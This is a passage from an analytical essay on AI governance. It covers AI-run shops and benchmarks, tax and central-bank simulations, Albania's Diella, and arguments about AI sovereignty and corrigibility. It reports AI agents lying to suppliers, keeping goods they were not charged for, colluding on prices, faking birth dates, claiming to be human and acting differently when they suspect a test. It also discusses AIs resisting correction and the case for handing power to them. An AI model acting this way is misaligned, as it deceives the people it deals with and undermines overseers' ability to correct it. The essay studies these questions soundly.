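so it doesn't invest. The governor could promise not to interfere, but it would be tempted to break the promise whenever it thought it could run a particular system better. The more capable it was, the more often it would think so, and the more often it might be right. Towns would have good reason to invest only if something outside the governor's control, such as a court it could not overrule, held it to its promise. A governor under such a court would no longer be all-powerful.

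## What AI systems have done when put in charge of small economies and public tasks

No country has yet given an AI system power that only a court could restrain. But companies have put AI systems in charge of shops and vending machines, researchers have let them run simulated economies, and a few governments have given them a public role. These jobs are much smaller than governing, but they give some direct evidence of how AI handles late deliveries, limited cash and people who want something from it.

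### Fifteen real businesses

On November 30, 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had three leading models each start five real businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and email, and the models had to work without human help, deliver within 24 hours and sell something customers could not get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money.

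| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first by doing very little. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and read the delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers. Fable sold far more but spent heavily on advertising. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists Fable's worst result as a $503 loss on a business selling same-day funeral programs. Gemini was the most independent, but it twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms.

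Fable's five businesses took in $698 and spent about $1,711 in three days. Few human founders would make a profit that quickly, so the losses alone are weak evidence of how well Fable runs a business. Fable turned 1.7 percent of clicks on its advertisements into sales, while businesses run by people typically turn about 4 percent. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640, nearly enough to break even if the cost of filling the extra orders is ignored. These figures also leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs did not publish.

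### A simulated year with a vending machine

Models do much better in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer, simulated test. A model starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers, bargains by email, orders stock and sets prices. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance.

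In late September 2026 the best model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, in second place, and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Andon Labs once estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, four times the best score. The record has risen by about $822 a month. At that pace it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, though AI progress may not be steady.

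Earlier models failed in more basic ways. In the first version of the test, Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), models misread delivery schedules, forgot orders and sometimes never recovered. One decided that the vending machine's $2 daily fee was a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The best models now work through the whole simulated year, and Andon Labs sees no sign that their performance declines.

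The better models have also learned to cheat. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged prices about a fifth lower than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that nobody had charged it for. When several models ran rival machines at the same location, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. The newer Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it. Under their instructions, only the final bank balance counted. A governor judged on a single figure, such as national output, might be tempted in the same way.

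Claude Fable 5.2 did badly because it recognized the test and remembered details from the paper that described it, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. When a supplier went out of business, Fable took this for a trap, and it correctly suspected that its trading partners were simulated. It placed only small orders, missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

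### Twenty machines against a formula

Vending-Bench compares models mainly with one another. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also compares them with an ordinary inventory formula. The models and the formula each ran 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. New stock took three days to arrive, and each visit to refill a machine cost 35 yuan. The formula estimated demand from the previous 30 days and counted the stock already on order.

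| Manager | Cash and stock after 180 days (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 |
| Inventory formula | 211 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 |

As in the beer game, most models lost to a simple rule, but GPT-6.1 Sol beat it by almost half. Running out of money was no longer a problem, since every run ended with more than it started with. The models still had trouble managing supplies. Sonnet wasted almost nothing, but its machines were empty a quarter of the time. In one run, Kimi ordered 80 more units of a product that had not sold for a month, when it already had 2,158 in the warehouse. GLM tried to send out stock it did not have, corrected the mistake, and repeated it five days later.

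The AI models did not reliably do better with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs with AI models, assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Shi and colleagues caution that this does not prove the models failed to learn, because weather, holidays and stock levels had also changed. The simulation had no rivals and no suppliers to bargain with. Its customers followed a formula based on sales from 99 real machines, but Shi and colleagues chose how strongly customers responded to prices without checking this against the sales records.

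### Project Vend and other real shops

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop with real customers in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. At one point, Claude also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of its AI-run vending businesses had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in to help. The agents often prioritized pleasing customers over earning money.

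By December 2025 the office shop was profitable, which The Decoder attributes to better software and more bureaucracy. For example, Claude now had to check prices and delivery times before quoting a customer. A government that put an AI in charge of an office might gain as much from good procedures as from a cleverer model.

Customers could still manipulate it, and it made legal mistakes. It was ready to agree on a fixed price for onions it would buy months later, until someone pointed out that American law has banned onion futures since 1958. Wall Street Journal reporters talked another AI shopkeeper into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The newer models in the December 2026 test made only 12 sales, too few to tell whether they resist such pressure better.

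Results from larger premises are mixed. In spring 2026, Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Mona a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reported on it two weeks later. In September, a reporter visited the company's AI-run store in San Francisco and found no customers and a business losing money fast. A new café run by an AI attracts curious visitors, so strong business in the first two weeks is weak evidence of how it will do later.

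### Setting taxes for simulated workers

A tax policy changes how everyone in an economy behaves, which a single shop rarely does. The best-known test of AI at setting taxes is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues first described in 2020 and published in *Science Advances* in 2022. In their simulated world, workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses for money. Some are much better at building than others. An AI planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and shares the revenue equally. The workers learn to earn as much as they comfortably can under those taxes, while the planner learns which taxes work best.

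The planner's score was

score = equality × productivity

The score is productivity (total income) multiplied by equality, which is 1 if everyone earns the same and 0 if one worker earns everything. Suppose an untaxed economy produces 100 with an equality of 0.5, which gives a score of 50. If taxes cut output to 90 but raise equality to 0.65, the score rises to 58.5. An economy that produced only 50 but shared it equally would score the same as the untaxed one, so using this score means making a strong judgment about how much output equality is worth.

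Zheng and colleagues compared the planner with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the top bracket, if the government gives no weight to extra income for the richest, the formula becomes

top tax rate = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here *a* describes how quickly the number of people falls as income rises at the very top, and *e* is the percentage by which people's reported income rises when they keep 1 percent more of each extra dollar. With *a* = 1.5, the best top rate is 73 percent if *e* is 0.25 and 57 percent if *e* is 0.5. A government using the formula therefore has to know how people respond, which the AI planner could find out by trying different taxes.

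In the 2020 version, the planner scored 16 percent higher than the formula, even though the simulated workers had learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. This was a real success with workers who reacted to taxes, but these workers were small programs. The planner had also practiced on far more simulated tax years than any country has had, and its taxes took effect with almost no delay.

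Recent work replaces those programs with language models. In 2025 Seth Karten and colleagues described the LLM Economist, in which language models play up to a hundred workers with incomes and backgrounds based on American census data. Each worker decides how much to work, and another language model sets the taxes. These taxes raised the workers' overall welfare above what the Saez formula achieved, and a version in which the workers voted regularly did better still. Such workers are more lifelike than the earlier programs, but a language model playing a nurse in Ohio draws on what people have written about nurses, so it may be a poor guide to how nurses would respond to an untried tax.

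### AI as a central banker

Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer tested AI at setting interest rates in a 2021 paper for Germany's central bank. They built a model of how the American economy had responded to interest rates between 1987 and 2007, and trained a program to keep inflation and output close to their targets in this model. Its best rules reduced the combined misses from target by more than 43 percent compared with the Federal Reserve's actual decisions.

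This comparison favors the program in two ways. Hinterlang and Tänzer assumed that the economy would respond to the new rules as it had to the old ones, which is the assumption Lucas warned against. The period covers only 80 quarters and ends shortly before the 2008 financial crisis, so the program never faced the shock that would have tested it most.

In 2025 Sophia Kazinnik and Tara Sinclair had language models play the members of the Federal Reserve's interest rate committee. For the July 2025 meeting, the simulated committee came close to the real decision, which was to leave rates alone. Political pressure made the simulated members disagree more. Such a simulation could help predict what a committee will do, but it cannot show whether an AI would choose better interest rates, because it is judged by how closely it matches the choices people make.

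### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be minister for public procurement and would make public tenders "100% free of corruption". According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026), Albania's National Agency for Information Society built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella began as a chatbot that guided people through the government's online services.

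The title was largely symbolic. TechBriefly (2025) points out that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens aged at least 18. The German broadcaster DW reports that Rama is directly responsible for the virtual minister. He planned to move the awarding of tenders from ministries to Diella step by step, but Firstpost noted that the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be.

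A year later, investigators were looking into the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The actor Anila Bisha, whose face the avatar uses, has gone to court. She told DW that she had agreed to the use of her face for a chatbot but never for a minister. In September 2026 Rama presented Diella at the United Nations as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That purpose is closer to the chatbot's original job than to ending corruption in every tender.

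Even a perfectly honest judge of bids would have left much of the problem in place. If an official writes a tender for ambulances so that only one company's vehicle qualifies, an AI that scores the bids correctly will choose that company. To prevent this, the AI would also need to check how officials write the tenders, and someone independent would need to check the AI and the agency that maintains it.

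Albania has also planned to give 83 members of parliament an AI assistant each by the end of 2026. The assistants would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses in debates, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. They would be advisers with no vote, but members who relied on the same suggestions might start to make similar arguments.

### The United Arab Emirates

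The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more clearly defined role. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help draft and revise laws. The plan was to connect national and local laws with court rulings and public services, track each law's effects and suggest changes. The government expected this to cut the time needed to make laws by up to 70 percent. In June 2025 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a national AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026.

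As with the tax cut in a recession, deciding faster would not shorten the wait for a law to have its full effect. Tracking a law's effects could matter more, because officials would notice a bad law sooner. In either case, ministers and rulers still make the decisions. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how often they simply accept the AI's advice, and so how much influence it has.

### From worlds that reset to a country that cannot

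None of these systems was a central planner or a sovereign.

| System | Role | Real power | What it had to cope with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated vending machines | Operator | None | Delays of days, simulated traders, shocks that the designers had written in |
| Real shops and small businesses | Operator | Over small sums | Delays of days, real customers, everyday surprises |
| Simulated tax planners | Operator | None | Workers who adapt, almost no delay |
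| Simulated interest rate rules | Operator | None | Delays of months, people who never adapt, no major crisis |
| Diella | Operator on paper | Undisclosed | Bidders with a lot to gain, contracts that can run for years |
| UAE cabinet system | Adviser | None of its own | Everything a cabinet faces, but ministers decide |

Only Diella and the UAE's system had jobs that could involve long delays, real people and unfamiliar shocks all at once, and neither has a published record of decisions to compare with those of human officials.

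In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested whether success in simulation carries over to people by having paid volunteers play a simplified version of the tax game. Taxes based on the AI's policy did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times productivity, so the 16 percent advantage had largely disappeared. The AI's taxes did better on a measure that gave more weight to the poor. It is encouraging that they worked at all on people the AI had not encountered before, but these people were playing a short game for small sums.

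Rankings can also change between a simulation and the real world. GPT-6 Astra earned the most in the simulated year, but its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, sold nothing in the real test. Fable 5.2 came twelfth in the simulation but made almost all the real sales. Unlike the simulated vending machine, a real business has to find its own customers. The tests also differed in length and used different versions of Astra, so this comparison is only suggestive.

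Fable's suspicion of the simulation raises a harder problem, because an AI that thinks it is being tested may behave differently in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Anthropic has said little about how its behavior changed. A government that tried out an AI governor in ten regions would want to know whether it would behave the same way when running all hundred.

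Failures in these small tests probably carry over to government better than successes do. A model that loses track of its orders in a simple simulated shop is unlikely to keep track of them in a ministry. But evidence of failure goes out of date quickly. The office shop went from losses to profits in six months, so the mistakes of today's models are weak evidence of how a superintelligent AI would perform.

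Resetting a simulation also lets researchers average over many runs. In AutoVend, Kimi's results varied from run to run by almost half of their average. Suppose an AI governor doubles national income each decade in 19 out of 20 simulated runs and ruins the country in the other. After five decades, average income across all the runs would be

(0.95 × 2)⁵ ≈ 25

times its starting level, which would be an excellent score. But the chance of avoiding ruin for all five decades is only 0.95⁵, or 77 percent. Researchers could restart the ruined runs, whereas a real country would have only one.

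## The case for giving one system full power, and the case against

A country that gets only one try has good reason to ask who could stop its governor. Suppose an AI has passed every test and governs better than any cabinet. The country could still make it an operator that parliament can overrule, or a sovereign with the final say on everything, including its own removal.

### Why anyone would want a sovereign

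Part of the case for giving one system full power is Atreides's argument that even a moderately sized city is already too complicated for human teams to manage well. People fall back on mental shortcuts when they face more than they can think through. Governments then add rules to correct the resulting errors, which makes the system more complicated and leaves gaps where corruption grows. Better politicians would not help much, because their brains would have the same limits.

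A machine might also plan further ahead. Reser (2022), in *An Artificial Intelligence That Simulates Human Working Memory*, argues that a superintelligence, unlike people, would not need profit or status to motivate it. It could do without rival companies that duplicate one another's work and keep secrets, and it could plan over decades or centuries. Human politicians have little reason to pay for a flood barrier that will only become useful long after they leave office.

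Neither point yet explains why the AI should have full power. Suppose a good policy needs the approval of five separate bodies, and each approves good policies 80 percent of the time. The chance that it passes is

0.8⁵ ≈ 33 percent

The vetoes also stop bad policies. If each body approves a bad policy 40 percent of the time, only about 1 percent of bad policies get through all five. But this protection would matter less if the governor almost never proposed a bad policy, and the vetoes would still block two thirds of the good ones.

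The moral argument for handing over control is that people die unnecessarily while we delay. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) describes the view that if AI has proved to be better than people at curing diseases or preventing disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, to keep people in charge of those things. Those who hold this view point to self-driving cars, which they think should take over from human drivers once the figures show that they are safer. If an AI could prevent 20,000 deaths a year by running a country's hospitals, ten years of debate would lead to 200,000 preventable deaths.

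This is a powerful argument for letting AI run hospitals, but a weaker one for making it sovereign, because a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses where to go. Atreides and Reser don't quite ask for a single ruler either. Atreides wants governments to get policy advice from a varied group of AI systems, each based on a different human philosophy. Atreides's own lab was preparing such systems. Reser thinks many cooperating systems might do the job, and would keep a small market so that people could enjoy the rewards of their own work.

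### Choosing the destination

A sovereign would have to decide what the country should aim for, and it could not simply look up what the people want. Suppose three regions of equal size can afford only one project between them.

| Region | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Hospital | Railway | School |
| Center | Railway | School | Hospital |
| South | School | Hospital | Railway |

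Two regions out of three prefer the hospital to the railway, two prefer the railway to the school, and two prefer the school to the hospital. Whatever the governor builds, a majority would rather have something else. If it holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining project, the project it saves for last always wins, so a governor that could only set the order of the votes would still decide the result.

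The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no clever voting rule removes this kind of trouble. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society, and he set three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
- Society's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
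- No one person's ranking always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

No rule meets all three. This is a theorem, so a faster or cleverer machine cannot find an exception.

A governor could avoid the theorem by asking how strongly people feel. Suppose each region scores the projects out of 10. The North gives the hospital 10, the railway 4 and the school 0. The Center gives the railway 10, the school 9 and the hospital 0. The South gives the school 10, the hospital 5 and the railway 0. The school wins with 19 points, against 15 for the hospital and 14 for the railway. But if the North exaggerates and gives the railway 10 as well, the railway wins with 20, and the North avoids the school, which it wanted least. A very perceptive AI might detect the exaggeration, but it would still have to decide whether one person's 10 counts for as much as another's, which is a moral question.

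The same theorem applies to elected parliaments, so it gives no reason to prefer them to a machine. But the theorem does mean that a sovereign could never truthfully claim to be a neutral servant of the public will. The losing side in a parliament can raise the question again after the next election, while under a sovereign it could do so only if the sovereign allowed it.

### Being right and being in charge

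The idea that the wisest should rule goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to be kings. The political scientist Robert Dahl called it guardianship. Guardians would need to know what is good for everyone and how to bring it about, and have the virtue to put it ahead of their own interests. Dahl thought these demands were practically impossible to meet, and that no identifiable group had ever shown the necessary competence. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that a superintelligent AI might meet the demand for knowledge. Critics would then need an objection that holds even if the guardian knows best. One such objection is Dahl's view that people develop a sense of responsibility by governing themselves, and would lose it however well someone else governed them.

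The philosopher David Estlund calls it the expert/boss fallacy to infer that someone who knows best has the right to rule. A doctor may know that a patient needs an operation, but that does not give her the right to operate if the patient refuses. Similarly, knowing the best pension policy does not give an AI the right to impose it.

Defenders of AI rule can reply that a patient who refuses an operation mostly harms himself, while voters who reject a good policy also harm other people. Governments already force people into quarantine to protect others. This shows that consent is not always necessary. But courts and voters can hold the officials who order a quarantine to account if they decide the officials went too far, and nobody could do that to an AI with full power.

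Joseph Raz's account of authority sets a standard that is easier for a machine to meet. He held that an authority is legitimate if following its instructions helps people do better at what they already have reason to do. They do not have to understand its reasoning, as long as they can judge its record. Hikers can trust a mountain guide this way, and patients could trust a hospital AI based on how many of its patients survive.

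Rost thinks this is the most promising route to legitimate government by AI, but doubts it would work if the AI were vastly more capable than the people judging it. The AI could shape the statistics people used to judge it, and nobody would know how the country would have fared without it. A country could keep a few regions under human government for comparison, but an AI with full power could end the experiment.

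### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as nobody having the power to interfere in your life at will, whether or not they use it. A servant with a kind master may do as he pleases, but he depends on the master's goodwill. Under a benevolent sovereign, a whole country would be in the servant's position. Improving the sovereign's character would not help, because it would still have the power to interfere at will.

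Many people might accept this in exchange for longer and richer lives, and they would not obviously be wrong. The philosopher Thomas Simpson raised another difficulty in 2017, which is that in any society a large enough group of citizens could band together and overpower someone, so perhaps nobody has ever been free in Pettit's sense. Pettit's standard may therefore be more useful as a matter of degree. Coalitions of citizens are hard to assemble and tend to break up, while a sovereign AI would always hold its power and would not need allies.

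Designers could try to build an AI governor that cannot interfere arbitrarily. If they succeeded, the AI would no longer be sovereign, because its built-in limits would override its decisions.

### Getting rid of a bad ruler

Karl Popper thought that political philosophy should ask how to arrange institutions so that bad rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule, as philosophers had asked since Plato. He thought the great merit of democracy was that people can remove a government without bloodshed, and he did not claim that voters choose wisely.

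A simple example shows both the strength and the limits of this argument. Suppose elected governments make a serious mistake every 5 years. Each mistake costs 1 percent of national income a year until a new government reverses it 4 years later. On average, then, mistakes cost 0.8 percent of income a year. A sovereign AI makes such a mistake only once in 50 years, but nobody can reverse it, so after *t* years the expected cost is

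*t* / 50 percent of income a year

The AI costs the country less than elected governments would in each of the first 40 years. Its total cost since taking power stays lower for 80 years, which is longer than most people would have to live with it. After that, the country is worse off than it would have been under elected governments, and the gap keeps growing.

The AI would also correct some of its own mistakes, probably faster than a parliament would. If it had misjudged how people would respond to a tax, it would see this in the figures and adjust its policy. But it would have no reason to correct a mistake in its aims. An AI that gave too little weight to privacy would see a country with very little privacy and find nothing wrong. Errors of this kind are the strongest reason for someone else to have the power to remove the AI.

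One compromise is to give the AI full power for a limited time. In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days. Rost notes that Roman dictators lived among people who expected them to step down and could punish them if they did not. A superintelligent AI might not fear punishment, so its designers would have to make it willing to stop, which AI researchers call corrigibility. Nobody has yet shown how to guarantee this in a system clever enough to resist.

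People would also need to be able to take over again. *Ten Principles of AI Agent Economics* (2025) says that if technology companies employ only AI programmers, human programming skill may decline, and it predicts similar problems in policymaking. Even if an AI governed well for thirty years, few people would by then have any experience of running a treasury.

### Rost's six tests

Rost combines many of these objections into six tests for any proposal to put an AI in a governing role, and treats each test as necessary. The governor in Rost's main example has far less power than a sovereign. It has one defined area of responsibility, people can override it, its mandate expires unless they renew it, and it sincerely tries to do its job.

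| Test | Main problem with a superintelligent governor | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens cannot follow its reasons | New political theory |
| Accountability | Overseers cannot judge its explanations | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility | It may be able to resist correction | Technical progress, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | Citizens cannot effectively contest its decisions | New political theory |
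| Subsidiarity (leaving decisions to the lowest level that can handle them) | Its responsibilities keep growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | The country depends on a single system | Better institutions |

Rost calls the failures of legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience structural, meaning that they come from the gap in ability and would appear in any version of the proposal. But better institutions might repair two of them. Several AI systems that check one another could make the country less dependent on any single system, and independent courts could enforce the limits of the governor's mandate.

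Those limits would come under constant pressure. Legislators who saw the AI do well in one field would have good reason to hand it another. In a crisis it might exceed its powers, and people would forgive it if it succeeded. The boundaries between fields are also blurry. An AI responsible for epidemics could reasonably ask for control of the borders, then of schools, then of the wage subsidies that let sick people stay at home. Each step could be democratic and sensible, and the AI could still end up with full power over the country without anyone having voted to give it that.

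Rost's most original point is that the usual safeguards would fail together. A central bank may explain itself badly, but legislators can still question its governor and decline to reappoint him. Suppose each of three independent safeguards misses 20 percent of serious abuses. All three miss the same abuse only

0.2³ = 0.8 percent

of the time. But if all three depend on people being able to tell whether the AI's decisions were good, they will tend to miss the same abuses, and the figure could be as high as 20 percent.

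Rost may be too pessimistic about whether people could follow the AI's reasons. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. In the workshop that makes chairs and tables, anyone can use the shadow prices to confirm that no plan is worth more than 2,600, without knowing how the planner found the best one. A superintelligent governor might be able to justify many decisions this way. Rost accepts that the legitimacy problem would be solvable if the AI's reasoning were merely hidden from people rather than beyond their understanding. However, no such proof could justify the values the planners gave to chairs and tables.

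### How people could lose power without handing it over

The economist Roger Myerson, who helped develop mechanism design, thinks AI may concentrate power even if nobody appoints it to govern. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, Myerson (2026) divides workers into "networkers", who could do their jobs from home during the pandemic, and "caretakers", who had to be physically present. Motors replaced muscles, while the telegraph and telephone made human brains more useful. Large organizations came to need many educated people to process information, and Myerson suggests that the resulting growth of the middle class may have helped democracy spread. AI can now replace the networkers, which will make large organizations cheaper to run, so the world may have larger organizations with fewer people in charge.

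Myerson fears that AI could undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen their local foundations. For example, a national government that could run every town hall with software would no longer need capable people in each town, and those are the people who could organize opposition to it. Myerson also suggests taxing AI to subsidize human education, since employers may otherwise have less reason to pay for human intelligence.

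Carvalho explores an outcome he considers unlikely but very serious, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. His question of who controls the machine would be even more urgent if the machine were sovereign. A group that chose a sovereign's aims could get its way permanently, while a party that wins an election gets only a few years in office. Groups would therefore have reason to use almost any amount of money or violence to influence that choice.

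*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control even if there is no such group and no AI seeks power. Governments have looked after their citizens partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight the wars, governments will have less reason to listen to their citizens. Each replacement may be a sensible way to save money, so there may be no obvious moment to object.

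In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that such predictions underestimate existing institutions. Karl Marx saw real dangers in industrialization, such as falling wages and growing concentrations of wealth, and concluded that capitalism was heading for crisis. He did not foresee that democracies would break up monopolies and build welfare states. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and elections to handle advanced AI too, if people adapt them. Elections, for example, would need rules to stop someone from copying an AI voter a million times.

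The analogy is encouraging, but its strength depends on why those institutions worked. If Myerson and Kulveit are right, democracies shared the gains from industry partly because industry needed educated workers who could bargain, strike and vote. Workers replaced by AI could still vote, but their strikes would no longer do much economic damage.

One argument against giving a single system full power is that people would have no rival system to move to. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) considers a superintelligence that wants to take what people produce. Competition restrains it if people can flee to rival systems, but if it is the only one, it behaves like a "rational autocrat" and people are worse off. As an invented example, suppose people produce 100 when nobody taxes them, and 1 less for each percentage point of tax. A lone ruler collects the most at a rate of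 50 percent, when people produce 50 and keep 25. If a rival charged 20 percent, people could move there, produce 80 and keep 64.

### The dispute of November 2026

On November 25, 2026, Mills reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Her sources were people familiar with the company's internal discussions. Mills also cited a February interview in which Amodei favored handing decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake, once society has had time to adapt. She noted that he had also said people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often called for human control of AI, and that the company trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

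Leaders of rival companies had already spoken out against a handover to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference that month, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

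Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes and that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security. He said the article had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, adds that Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

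On the formal question, all three men say that AI should not rule. They also help lead companies that sell AI, and have commercial reasons to reassure the public. The views of the employees Axios described are harder to judge, because the public learned of them secondhand.

Amodei's distinction matters because most of the lives AI could save depend on it performing tasks. A hospital AI can read scans and plan operations without deciding how much the country spends on health. But some tasks are also acts of government. An AI that decides which patient receives a scarce liver has to weigh a young person's life against an old person's, and the legislature may never have set a rule for doing so. AI can also gain influence by taking on many tasks. If AI systems write a ministry's forecasts, draft its laws and inspect the results, the minister may keep final authority but have little influence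 over policy.

### What a better AI would change

A more capable AI would weaken some of these objections. It would come closer to the knowledge that Dahl thought no guardian could have, make fewer factual errors, and could explain itself better. But it would still face Arrow's theorem and Estlund's question of who made the expert the boss.

Objections about control become stronger as the AI improves, because a larger gap in ability makes the AI harder to contest, replace or do without. Even a perfectly obedient AI would become harder to overrule. Suppose human overseers review 100,000 of its decisions and catch 90 percent of the bad ones, but also reject 5 percent of the good ones.

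| Share of the AI's decisions that are good | Bad decisions stopped | Good decisions stopped | Share of rejections that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 9,000 | 4,500 | 33 percent |
| 99 percent | 900 | 4,950 | 85 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 90 | 4,995 | 98 percent |

The overseers are equally good at their job in every row, but in the last row they are wrong 98 percent of the time when they overrule the AI. Voters might reasonably ask why the country still pays them. Without them, however, 90 more bad decisions would go ahead. Keeping them is worthwhile if an average bad decision does more than about 56 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one. That is unlikely for school timetables, but easy to believe for decisions about whether to start a war or cancel an election.
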